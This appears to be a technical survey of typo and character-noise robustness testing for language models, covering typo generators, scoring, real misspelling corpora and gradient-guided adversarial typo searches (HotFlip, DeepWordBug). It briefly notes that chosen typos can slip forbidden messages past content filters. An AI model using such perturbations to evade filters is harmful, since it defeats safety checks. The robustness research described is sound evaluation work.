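# Typos, scrambled letters and other character-level noise as robustness tests for language systems

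## What a typo test measures

A typo test measures how well a language system handles misspelled input. The tester takes sentences or questions that already have good answers and changes some letters within the words, leaving the words in place. Researchers call these changes character-level noise. The tester then runs the system on the clean and misspelled versions and compares the results. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran an early version of this test on three translation systems. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 language models in twelve languages in the same way.

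A short arithmetic question, in a clean version and three altered ones, shows what the method depends on.

| Version | Text | A reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A library lends 48 books on Monday and 17 on Tuesday. How many books does it lend in total? | 65 |
| One typo | A library lends 48 books on Monday and 17 on Tuesady. How many books does it lend in total? | 65 |
| Inner letters scrambled | A lrairby lndes 48 bokos on Madnoy and 17 on Tsaudey. How mnay bokos deos it lned in ttaol? | 65, more slowly |
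| One digit changed | A library lends 47 books on Monday and 17 on Tuesday. How many books does it lend in total? | 64 |

The single typo barely slows a reader down. The scrambled version takes more effort, but even someone who never works out "lrairby" can see that the answer is the sum of two numbers. Noise of this kind is recoverable, meaning that a reader can work out the original wording, or at least the correct answer. The version with the changed digit is the easiest of the three to read, but it ruins the test because a reader cannot tell that the number used to be 48. If the tester keeps 65 as the label (the answer that counts as correct), a system that answers 64 has done the sum properly and is still marked wrong.

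### Why testers misspell the input

In a 2021 post about spelling correction, Google said that one in ten search queries contains a misspelling. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a language-model chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of the free-form queries in a hand-coded sample. The chatbot had only 96 users, and 6% of them wrote 80% of the queries, so the figure mostly reflects the typing of a few people. Both figures are shares of queries, not words. If one query in ten contains a misspelling and queries are several words long, only a few words in a hundred are misspelled.

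The other reason is that people can understand text despite many of these errors. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German passage with scrambled inner letters to a native speaker who did not know the internet meme behind it. The speaker translated it easily, while the translation systems produced nonsense. One reader and one passage are thin evidence about human reading in general, but they show that the passage still held the information needed to translate it, so missing information does not explain the systems' failure.

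In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy on held-out data, meaning test items from the same source as the training data, often overestimates how good a system is. One remedy they propose is the invariance test, which changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes anyway. They tried it on two models that judge whether two questions are duplicates, both about 91% accurate on clean text. When one character was swapped with its neighbour, one model's answer changed on 18.2% of the question pairs and the other's on 12.0%. The answers of three commercial sentiment detection services changed on 5.6% to 10.4% of tweets. An invariance test is easy to run because it needs no labels, but some of the changed answers may have gone from wrong to right.

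These models are old and small by 2026 standards, but the pattern persists. Zhao and colleagues describe an example in which OLMo 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, solves a word problem about a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle. It gives the correct answer, 500, in English, German and Russian, but gets the problem wrong in all three languages when the text contains a few typos, such as "piecrs" for "pieces".

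### The inference, and how it breaks

The reasoning behind a typo test is that a system is fragile if its output gets worse when only the spelling of a question changes and the request stays the same. This reasoning can fail if the noise changes the task, or if the noise doesn't resemble anything users write.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, made the condition about the task explicit. A change to the input points to a weakness only if it does not make a different output the right one. They turned this into a sum. Let *s* be the similarity between the original sentence and the altered one, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the fraction of the translation's original score that the alteration destroys. The alteration counts as a success against the system when

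*s* + *d* > 1, which is the same as *d* > 1 − *s*.

A test exposes a fault only if the output loses more than the input, which means the sum of the input similarity and the share of the translation score lost must exceed 1. In one of their French-to-English systems, the researchers replaced three words per sentence with the vocabulary words that did the most harm. The translations lost 25.6% of their score, but the input similarity fell to 0.743, so the sum was 0.999. When the researchers allowed only misspellings of the original word, mostly made by swapping letters, the translations lost 23.6% and the input similarity was 0.866, so the sum was 1.102. By this measure, only the misspellings exposed a fault in the system, although the freer replacements lowered the translation score slightly more.

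The weakness is in *s*, which Michel and colleagues computed with chrF, a score that counts the runs of characters two texts share. chrF treats a word with two swapped letters as almost unchanged, which is usually fair, but it would treat "47" in place of "48" the same way. Test designers therefore also protect words where they know a typo could change the meaning. Zhao and colleagues exclude digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred" from their typo generator, and they keep the task instructions in the prompt free of typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a typo test that protects "not", "no", "never" and "without" to keep typos from reversing a sentence's meaning. These lists miss some cases, such as real-word errors, where a typo produces another valid word ("form" for "from").

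A test with unrealistic noise can expose a real weakness that the system's users may never notice. The typo rate matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues tested at 10, 40 and 70 typos per hundred words. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992), a survey of three decades of spelling research, gives rates for real text: about 0.05% of words in newswire copy, 1.5% to 2.5% in handwritten essays, and 5% to 6% in typed conversations between deaf users of text telephones. Only the lowest of the three test rates comes anywhere near these.

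Scores also depend on the kind of typo. Zhao and colleagues tested the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on grade-school mathematics with 40 typos per hundred words. The model scored 42.7 when the typos followed the keyboard layout, 26.0 when they ignored it, and 36.2 when they were real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Testing only with typos that ignored the layout would have made the model look much worse than it is on errors people actually make.

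### Four operators and a distance

Nearly every program that generates typos uses four kinds of edit, called operators. Deletion drops a letter ("Moday" for "Monday"), insertion adds one ("Mondfay"), substitution replaces one letter with another ("Mobday"), and a swap, or transposition, exchanges two adjacent letters ("Modnay").

The set of edits used in typo tests comes from research on spelling correction that is decades older than the tests. Frederick Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) describes a program based on the assumption that a word missing from its dictionary contained at most one mistake: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a single transposition. The program searched the dictionary for a word that would match under that assumption. In a test run on garbled text, it identified the right word for over 95% of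 these errors. A typo generator reverses the procedure, starting from the correct word and making one of the four mistakes.

Damerau's assumption suited his text: Kukich reports that he found exactly one of the four errors in about 80% of misspelled words. The share varies with the material and the language. Only 6% of 50,000 misspellings from scientific databases contained more than one error, compared with 31% of those in a corpus of handwritten student essays. *Spelling Error Patterns in Brazilian Portuguese* reports so many mistakes with accent marks that Damerau's figures are mostly unsuitable for building spelling correctors unless accents are ignored. Making one random edit per word therefore approximates English typing fairly well, but other writing less closely.

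Edit distance measures how far a misspelling is from the original. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, and the dictionary entry at NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to his 1965 paper on error-correcting codes. A common variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, also counts a swap of neighbouring characters as one edit, so "form" is one edit from "from" under the variant and two under Levenshtein distance.

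Edit distance does not measure how much meaning is lost. If swapping two adjacent letters counts as one edit, "Madnoy" is three edits from "Monday" (one swap and two substitutions), while "47" is one edit from "48". Most readers of the library question will still recover the day, but none will recover "48" from "47".

### Tokens and scores

In most language systems, a component called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, often whole words or pieces of words, and the model receives these rather than individual letters. A misspelling can therefore change how the text is split, as well as its letters. For example, a tokenizer that keeps "Tuesday" whole may break "Tuesady" into several fragments.

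The tester needs a score to show that output got worse. When each item has one right answer, as in multiple choice or arithmetic, the score is accuracy, the share of the system's answers that match the label. Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many acceptable translations.

*Bleu* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced the best-known automatic score for machine translation. BLEU compares a system's output with professional reference translations. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, averages the four shares with a geometric mean, and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Papineni et al. explain that a translation must match the references in length, word choice and word order to score high. Testers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. The score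 gives no credit for synonyms, and isolated mistakes affect it strongly. One wrong word in the middle of a sentence, such as a misspelling copied from the input, can spoil ten matches: the word itself, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four.

COMET, a newer score, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. In its standard form, it takes the source sentence, the system's translation and a reference translation, and predicts how a human judge would rate the system's translation. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would score low. A typo tester has to decide whether to give COMET the clean source or the misspelled one, and the choice can change the score for the same translation.

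### Random typos and searched typos

Belinkov and Bisk generated their synthetic misspellings without access to the inner workings of the systems they tested. Michel and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each word would affect the model's error.

Random noise estimates a system's average accuracy over possible misspellings, while a search for harmful misspellings estimates its worst-case accuracy. Suppose that each question in a test allows 40 different one-letter misspellings, and that a system fails on exactly one of them. A random misspelling hits the bad case one time in 40, so the system's accuracy over many questions is 97.5%. A search that tries all 40 always finds the bad case, so accuracy drops to zero. In practice no search tries every misspelling, so the measured accuracy is an upper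 limit on worst-case accuracy, and a more thorough search could produce a lower figure.

Typos found by searching for a model's weaknesses have their own metrics. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of searches, each starting from a given input, that find an alteration that makes the model fail. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful alteration is in place. Neither metric predicts what ordinary users will experience, because they don't choose their typos to make the model fail. Average accuracy, however, is the wrong measure when someone is deliberately choosing typos to get a forbidden message past a content filter.

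Searching for edits also makes it less safe to assume that the task stays the same. A search keeps any edit that changes the output, and few edits do that as reliably as one that changes the question. On the library question, an unrestricted search would probably change the digits, which random noise would hit only by chance. Earlier studies had often asked people only how similar two texts were. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking them whether the edit preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting it only if the average rating is at least 4.

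## Generating synthetic typos

A typo generator takes clean text and returns misspelled text. Its designer chooses which operators it uses, which words it alters, where in a word the error falls, how many errors it makes and what it leaves unchanged. Depending on these choices, a generator set to "10% noise" may misspell ten words in a hundred or nearly fifty.

### Operators and the words they can change

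Deletion, insertion, substitution and swap each come in several versions, and test designers have added scrambling and duplication.

| Operator | What it does | "garden" becomes | Words it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap, ends fixed | Exchanges two neighbouring inner letters | gadren | Four letters or more |
| Inner scrambling | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | gedran | Four letters or more |
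| Full scrambling | Shuffles all letters | dnarge | Two letters or more |
| Keyboard-neighbour replacement | Puts the letter of a nearby key in place of the right one | gsrden | Any word |
| Random replacement | Puts any other character in place of the right one | gaxden | Any word |
| Deletion | Drops a letter | garen | Two letters or more, since a one-letter word would vanish |
| Insertion | Adds a letter | gardfen | Any word |
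| Duplication | Types a letter twice | gardden | Any word |

Belinkov and Bisk keep the first and last letters in place for both swaps and inner scrambling, so only words of at least four letters can change. "The", "of" and "not" never change, and neither does "book", because its two inner letters are the same. A plain shuffle can also return the original word by chance. This happens half the time for a four-letter word with two different inner letters, one time in six for a five-letter word with three, and almost never for a ten-letter word with eight, which has 40,320 possible inner orders. Unless the program rejects unchanged results, inner scrambling leaves many short words intact and heavily disrupts long ones.

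To replace a letter, the designer has to decide where the new one comes from. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, drew it from all characters, including punctuation, with equal probability, which turned "card" into "car¿". Keyboard-neighbour replacement imitates a finger landing one key off, so it needs a table of which keys count as neighbours. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, give the letter S five neighbours (A, W, D, Z and X). Zhao and colleagues allow only A and D, the keys on the same row, because older research on typing found that sideways slips were more common.

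The table also has to match the keyboard layout. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) uses QWERTZ for German, AZERTY for French and QWERTY for English and Portuguese. On a French keyboard the key to the right of A is Z, so "gzrden" is a plausible typo for "garden" but "gsrden" is not.

A fixed table treats every neighbour as equally likely. *KeySense* (2026), a system for people who type on a touchscreen with all ten fingers resting on the glass, instead generates typos from measurements of where people's fingertips landed. For each letter, the generator fits a statistical model to the landing points around the key, then simulates a new landing point. A point on a neighbouring key produces a substitution, and a point between keys produces a deletion. The generator also simulates resting fingers that press keys by accident. This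 is closer to real typing than a neighbour table, but only for that unusual posture.

The gain from using neighbouring keys may be modest. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) kept the number of edits equal and varied only whether the wrong letter came from a neighbouring key. Across five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 3.07 percentage points with neighbouring letters and 3.61 with arbitrary ones.

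Insertions vary in the same way. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) insert a random character at a random place ("wxhale" for "whale"). Hu and colleagues add the letter of an adjacent key next to the intended one ("pasd" for "pad"), as when a thumb covers two keys, and treat duplication ("papper") as a separate error made by holding a key too long. Hu and colleagues also delete spaces ("aweek"), and Gan and colleagues add extra ones. Edits to spaces don't change the letters inside words, so testers should report them separately from character-level noise.

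### Which words, and where in the word

Belinkov and Bisk put one swap or one keyboard error into every word that could take it. Most later generators alter only some words. To make noisy training data, Karpukhin and colleagues left each token unchanged with 60% probability and applied each of four operators with 10% probability. Peters and Martins raised the share of altered words from 10% to 100% to see how quickly translation quality fell.

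A generator can choose typo positions uniformly or with weights. Karpukhin and colleagues choose the position uniformly but never swap the first or last character. The swap generator of Heigold and colleagues moves through each word from left to right and swaps characters at each position with a fixed probability. A letter that has just moved right can move again at the next step, so it may end up several places from where it started.

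The damage also depends on how the edits are distributed among words. Hu and colleagues found that three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%. The totals are similar, at 60 and 50 edits per hundred words, so counting edits alone would not have revealed the difference. Hu and colleagues attribute it to context, since a reader can often use the surrounding words to repair a word with one error, but a word with three errors may be too damaged to repair.

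### Why "5% noise" is ambiguous

A rate of 5% may refer to characters or to words. Suppose that a generator alters each character independently with probability *p*. A word of *n* letters stays clean only if every one of its letters does, so the probability that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each character has a 5% chance of being changed, a six-letter word has a 1 − 0.95^6 chance, or about 26%, of containing a typo. The chance is about 40% for a ten-letter word and just under 10% for a two-letter word. To misspell only 5% of six-letter words, a tester would have to set the rate per character to about 0.85%.

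Heigold and colleagues say that, with six-letter words, replacing 10% of characters amounts to a typo in every second word, and replacing 20% amounts to one typo per word. The second figure is an average, so at 20% per character some six-letter words receive two or three errors and about a quarter receive none.

A rate per word is also ambiguous, because the program may alter an exact number of words or a random number. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a typo test as a baseline and draws the number of typos from a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. With 20 eligible tokens and a probability of 10%, the average is two typos, but about 12% of prompts get none. The table compares four meanings of "10%" on a text of a hundred six-letter words.

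| Source | What the 10% refers to | Result in 100 six-letter words |
|---|---|---|
| Heigold and colleagues | Chance of replacing each character | About 60 wrong characters, spread over about 47 words |
| Peters and Martins | Share of words altered | 10 words with one error each |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of typos divided by number of words | 10 typos, in 10 words or slightly fewer |
| *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* | Chance per eligible token | 10 typos on average, usually between 4 and 16, if each word is one token |

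The rate a tester sets can also differ from the rate in the finished text. If the operator swaps letters but keeps the first and last in place, a setting of 100% changes only words of four or more letters. It is safer to count the misspelled words afterwards and report that number too.

### What to protect

Heigold and colleagues' swap generator did not protect numbers, and it turned a card payment of $10.74 into $1.074. They note that an experienced reader could repair the misspelled words in that sentence but not the amount. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude all numerals from editing. They also leave unchanged the option letters of multiple-choice questions and the instructions on how to format an answer, because a model that gets the format wrong can lose points on a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

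Programming tasks need more care, because a typo in a function's name or in the example tests could make a correct program fail. A typical task gives the model the first line of a function and a description in English, and the model writes the rest. Hu and colleagues misspell only the description and leave the function's name and the example tests intact.

Many prompts also contain a few solved examples before the real question. Zhao and colleagues add typos to the questions in these examples but keep the answers clean. Gan and colleagues leave the examples clean, reasoning that users would copy them from somewhere. Both choices are defensible, but they test different things, since clean examples still show the model what properly spelled questions look like.

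A generator can also check whether an edit has produced a real word. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, reject any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary, which rules out most real-word errors. These errors arise because real words, especially short ones, are often one edit apart. For example, "cat" is one edit from "car", "cut", "bat" and "at". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, considered such a check unnecessary. They argued that a typo would almost never produce a word, because there are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters and at most 50,000 words in a typical dictionary. That reasoning applies to strings drawn at random, but not to typos, which are one edit away from a real word.

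### MulTypo, step by step

Zhao and colleagues combined most of these choices in MulTypo, a generator that covers twelve languages. They illustrate it with the sentence "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely" and a typo rate of 0.1.

MulTypo first multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result. The sentence has ten words, so it receives one typo.

Next, MulTypo picks a word, weighting each one by the square root of its length because longer words tend to contain more typos. "Instructions" has twelve letters and a weight of 3.46, while "our" has three letters and a weight of 1.73, so "instructions" is twice as likely to be picked. MulTypo skips one-letter words and any word that contains a digit or a number word, which excludes "One" if the check ignores capitals. The weights of the other nine words add up to 19.86, so "instructions" has about a 17%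 chance of being picked and "of" has about 7%.

The check for number words also matches them inside longer words, so it protects "money" (because of "one"), "often" ("ten") and "weight" ("eight"). The English list leaves out "half", "third" and "twice", which matter just as much in an arithmetic problem.

MulTypo then chooses an operator, with a probability of 15.25% for insertion and 28.25% each for replacement, deletion and transposition. Insertion is less likely because a study of keystroke logs found it less common than the other three. MulTypo never chooses the first letter of a word as the position for the typo. The weights for the other letters rise in equal steps from 0.1 for the second to 0.2 for the last, so the last letter is twice as likely to be chosen as the second.

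In the example, the program draws a transposition at the sixth letter and produces "instrcutions". MulTypo swaps neighbouring letters only if they are typed with different hands in standard ten-finger typing, as U and C are. This imitates the two hands getting slightly out of sync. Five of the eleven pairs of neighbouring letters in "instructions" qualify. If the program had drawn a replacement at the same position, it would have used a neighbour of U on the same row and written "instryctions" or "instrictions". A deletion would have given "instrctions".

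At higher typo rates, the program repeats the process. After each typo it halves the word's weight, so "instructions" drops from 3.46 to 1.73, the same as "our". This spreads the typos out, but a word can still get a second one. A validity check keeps a later edit from undoing an earlier one. Without it, "number" could become "nymber" and then "number" again, and the program would count two typos in a correctly spelled word.

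For transpositions, MulTypo treats the space after a word as an extra character, so the word's last letter can swap places with it. In one of the German examples, "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile".

MulTypo imitates typing on physical keyboards only, so it doesn't model thumb typing on phones or autocorrect. It also leaves out Chinese, which people type through an input method that converts keystrokes into characters.

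### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues tested MulTypo against a simpler generator that used the same four operators but ignored keyboard layout. For each language, they took 30 sentences and used 15 for each generator, five at each typo rate (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7). At least 15 people per language then judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural.

In English, participants judged an average of 10.00 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.79 for the simpler generator. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. In Arabic, the simpler generator scored slightly higher (6.60 against 6.00), but the difference was not significant.

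The instructions probably favored MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard and mentioned the keyboard layout and adjacent keys as examples, so participants knew to look for the property that separated the two generators. The study also had no sentences with real human typos, so we don't know how those would have scored. More than half of the participants for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian described themselves as non-native speakers with basic skills, which weakens the results for those languages.

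In every language, participants also found the sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, whichever generator had produced the typos.

A high naturalness score also doesn't show that readers can recover the original text, because the participants judged whether a person might have made the errors and never had to work out the original words. Typing "car" for "cat" is a natural slip, since R and T are neighbours on the keyboard, yet a reader may have no way of noticing it. "Gar#den" doesn't look like a human typo but is easy to read.

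### How a search chooses typos

Unlike the generators described so far, a search uses the system under test to find the typos that most reduce its performance. Three well-known methods differ in how much of the typo they choose at random.

HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, needs access to the model's inner workings. Like the search by Michel and colleagues, it uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For a given position in the text, let *g*(*c*) be the gradient for character *c*. Replacing character *a* with character *b* then changes the loss by approximately

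*g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*).

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position, so the program doesn't have to try each one. To combine several edits, it keeps the ten most promising sets of changes at each step and extends those.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a model that sorted news stories into four topics. By editing about 4% of the characters, HotFlip could usually make the model choose the wrong topic. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Other edits included "pas!t" for "past" and "llps" for "Alps". Few people would type any of these, but people could still read the stories. Crowd workers who sorted them by topic had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean text and 85.71% on the altered text. A typo such as "car" for "cat" is more natural but more likely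 to mislead a human reader.

Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug needs only the model's output scores. In one version, it replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the score for the model's prediction falls. It then misspells the words in order, starting with the one that caused the largest fall, by randomly swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters until it reaches a limit on edits. A swap counts as two edits and the others count as one, as in Levenshtein distance.

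The program searches only for which words to alter, and that choice accounts for nearly all the damage. In one test, a model judged whether restaurant and business reviews, averaging 130 words, were positive. With up to 30 edits allowed, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.4% when the program picked words at random, and to 37.8% when it picked them by rank. The kind of typo made little difference because the model looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated every misspelling as the same unknown word.

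Gan and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and restricted the search to errors people make at a keyboard: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter or adding an extra space. Their program uses gradients to find the most influential words in a question. It then makes a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of those words, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It repeats this until it reaches the required number of edits.

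Four edits chosen in this way lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 43.7% to 27.1%. Four random typos from the same list of errors lowered it only to 39.2%.

Each of these typos is plausible by itself, but the combination is not. Suppose a question has 40 words, ten of them especially influential. If four typos fall on four different words at random, the chance that all four hit influential words is about 0.2%. A search puts them there every time. Restricting the operators makes each misspelling realistic, but the search still places the misspellings according to the model's weaknesses rather than how people type.

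### What to record

The best record is the noisy text, saved next to the clean text. Anyone can then run another system on the same misspellings, even if the generator has changed or disappeared. Hu and colleagues also keep edit scripts, which list every change so that others can reconstruct it. An entry for the MulTypo example might read: item 212, seed 3, word 9, letters 6 and 7 swapped, "instructions" to "instrcutions".

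The seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so the same program with the same seed produces the same typos. Hu and colleagues base each question's seed on its identifier. If a single random sequence ran through the whole test set, removing one question could change the typos in every question after it. They also repeat each test with five seeds, which shows how much the score depends on which typos are generated.

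To make new noise of the same kind, other researchers also need the settings:

- the operators and their probabilities, including whether the first and last letters can move
- the keyboard layout and the list of neighbours for each key
- the rule for choosing words and positions
- the rate, with its unit, and the share of words that actually changed
- the protected words, and whether the program looks for them inside longer words
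- the parts of the prompt that received typos
- what the program does when an edit leaves a word unchanged or produces another real word
- the version of the code

Belinkov and Bisk released their code, and Zhao and colleagues published MulTypo as a Python package. Using the same version of either settles many of these details.

Typos found by search need a longer record because they depend on the exact version of the model that guided the search, the number of edits allowed and the number of candidates considered at each step. Gan and colleagues saved the questions from their search and reused them on larger models, including some whose inner workings they could not access. A fixed set lets every later model be tested on the same questions, though typos chosen to cause errors in one model will usually cause fewer in another.

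## Collecting real misspellings

A real misspelling is useful in a test only if the researcher knows which word the writer meant. For example, "form" may be a slip for "from" or the word the writer wanted. Researchers therefore look for sources that also contain corrections, such as the edit histories of shared documents, learners' essays with marked errors, and recordings of people typing.

### Edit histories

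Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its articles. Nelken and Yamangil (2008), in *Mining Wikipedia’s Article Revision History for Training Computational Linguistics Algorithms*, compared neighbouring versions of the same article to collect errors and their corrections. Max and Wisniewski (2010), in *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia’s Revision History*, did the same for French. Their corpus, WiCoPaCo, holds 408,816 edits in which a passage of up to seven words replaced another. It leaves out edits by bots, edits that changed only punctuation or capitals, and edits that rewrote too much of the sentence.

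Only some of the edits in WiCoPaCo concern spelling. In one, a vandal replaced "peace" with pre-dinner drinks ("l'apéro") in a phrase about promoting justice, solidarity and peace. In *Paraphrases et modifications locales dans l’historique des révisions de Wikipédia*, Dutrey, Bouamor and colleagues (2011) labelled 200 of the larger edits, those with an edit distance of at least four. All four annotators agreed that 60 were rewordings and 47 were factual corrections or vandalism, but they agreed on only nine corrections of spelling, grammar or typography.

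Wisniewski, Max and Yvon (2010), in *Recueil et analyse d’un corpus écologique de corrections orthographiques*, extracted 74,100 real-word errors and 72,493 non-word errors, where the misspelling is not a word, from WiCoPaCo. In 32.4% of the non-word errors, the correction only adds, removes or changes an accent. Wisniewski and colleagues hesitate to call most of these cases errors, since the writer may not have known how to type "É".

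In *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, Zesch (2012) collected German real-word errors from Wikipedia. The *RWSE Wikipedia Revision Dataset* (2012) gives each error as a pair of sentences, one with the error and one without. Zesch used such errors to test programs that detect real-word errors, and the statistical programs were much less precise than tests with artificial errors had suggested.

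For *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) built WikiTypo (also called WikiTypos), a dictionary of misspellings in six languages, with entries ranging from 3,300 for Hindi to 15,000 for German. They kept only misspellings one edit away from the correct word under Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap of two adjacent letters as two edits. This excludes common misspellings such as "freind" for "friend".

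*GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) collects edits from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and documentation along with their history. Programmers attach a short message to each set of changes, so Hagiwara and Mita searched for messages containing "typo". After they removed program code, 353,055 edits remained, 96% of them in English. Vandalism is less of a problem on GitHub because colleagues often review a change before accepting it. But programmers also make other changes alongside typo corrections, and about a third of the edits in a hand-labelled sample changed the meaning.

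### Essays and keystrokes

In an annotated essay, a person has read the whole text and judged what the writer meant. Belinkov and Bisk took German errors from MERLIN, a corpus of writing by language learners, and Czech errors from CzeSL, which contains essays by non-native speakers. They describe the Czech errors as extremely varied. Learners confuse "z" with "s" and "g" with "k", choose the wrong endings, and use colloquial forms. They also write "matke" for "matce", a form of the word for "mother", because they miss a consonant change that the ending requires. Many of these mistakes come from not knowing the language well, so they are a poor guide to how native speakers mistype.

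Edit histories and essays show only the errors that writers left in the text they saved or submitted. A keystroke log records every key, including backspace, so it also includes errors that the writer corrected while typing. Yukino Baba and Hisami Suzuki used such logs in 2012 to study corrected and uncorrected errors together. Logs are good evidence of how people mistype, but a chatbot test that used every logged error would be too harsh, because users correct some of those errors before they send a message.

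| Source | Who made the errors | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| WiCoPaCo, spelling errors (French) | Wikipedia contributors, probably more educated and more used to computers than most writers of French | Words wrongly split or joined; errors nobody corrected |
| RWSE data (German) | Wikipedia contributors | Misspellings that are not real words |
| WikiTypo (six languages) | Wikipedia contributors | Swapped letters, words with several errors, most names |
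| GitHub Typo Corpus (mostly English) | Programmers | Errors corrected under a message without the word "typo" |
| MERLIN (German), CzeSL (Czech) | Language learners | Native speakers' errors |
| Keystroke logs | People who agreed to have their typing recorded | Typing outside the recorded sessions |

### The lookup-table method

A list of misspellings is not yet a test, because it has no questions or translations attached. Belinkov and Bisk therefore moved the errors into a clean test set, using a lookup table:

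1. Collect pairs of misspelled and correct words.
2. Group the pairs by correct word, so that "because" might have the entries "becuase", "becouse" and "becasue".
3. Go through the clean test set and replace every word that has an entry. Leave all other words alone.
4. If a word has several misspellings, choose one at random, with equal probability.

If the table also lists "thier" and "there" as misspellings of "their", the sentence "They left early because their train was late" could become "They left early becouse there train was late". Two of the eight words have changed, and the reference translation stays the same.

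Belinkov and Bisk applied the method to translated TED talks, and Karpukhin and colleagues later did so too.

| Language | Words in Belinkov and Bisk's table | Errors per word | Test words replaced, Belinkov and Bisk | Test words replaced, Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% | 54% |
| German | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% | 39% |
| Czech | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% | 25% |

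The French table is almost fifty times as long as the German one but covers only one percentage point more of the test. A short list can cover this much because a few hundred common words make up much of any text. Coverage is lower for words longer than four letters, at 25% in German and 32% in Czech.

The two teams' French and Czech figures differ widely, although both took their errors from the same corpora. Neither paper explains why, but the teams may have prepared the table or split the text into words differently. Naming the corpus, as in "natural noise from WiCoPaCo", therefore doesn't fully describe a test.

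Coverage also limits how much noise a tester can add. When Karpukhin and colleagues set a 25% chance of replacing each German word, only 9.72% of the words changed, because most had no entry.

### How injected errors differ from real ones

Each misspelling in the table is real, but the text that comes out of it is not something a person wrote.

The method discards frequencies. If 500 people wrote "becuase" and one person wrote "becouse", the table gives both the same chance. It also misspells every listed word every time, while real writers usually get "because" right. Keeping the counts would solve the first problem, but to solve the second, the researcher would also need to know how often people spelled each word correctly.

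The errors also fall on different words. Longer words have more typos, but a table built from common words puts many errors into short ones. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used a milder version of the method, changing at most four words per sentence, on a test of English inference. Well over a third of the errors were still in function words, such as prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

A lookup table also ignores context. German writers often confuse "das" with "dass", which sounds the same, but mostly where "das" introduces a clause and hardly ever where it means "the". The table doesn't distinguish these uses, so it may turn "das Haus" ("the house") into "dass Haus", putting a real misspelling where few people would make it. It also chooses a spelling again at each occurrence of a word, whereas someone who thinks "definately" is correct will probably write it throughout a text.

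Finally, some of the collected "misspellings" are correctly spelled words. Zhao and colleagues note that WikiTypo includes replacements of one word by another with a different meaning. Two examples from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues show how hard it is to tell such replacements from real misspellings. In French, "je veux" ("I want") becomes "je veut", which has the wrong verb ending but sounds identical, so people do write it. In German, "hören" ("hear") becomes "hörten" ("heard"), which looks more like an editor changing the tense of a sentence. In both cases a reader can still tell that the request is to play an album.

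Training and testing on the same table of misspellings causes a separate problem, because the system may have already seen some of the test misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge some overlap. Karpukhin and colleagues avoid it by using natural errors only for testing. A researcher who needs natural errors for both could divide each word's misspellings between training and test.

### Filtering the pairs

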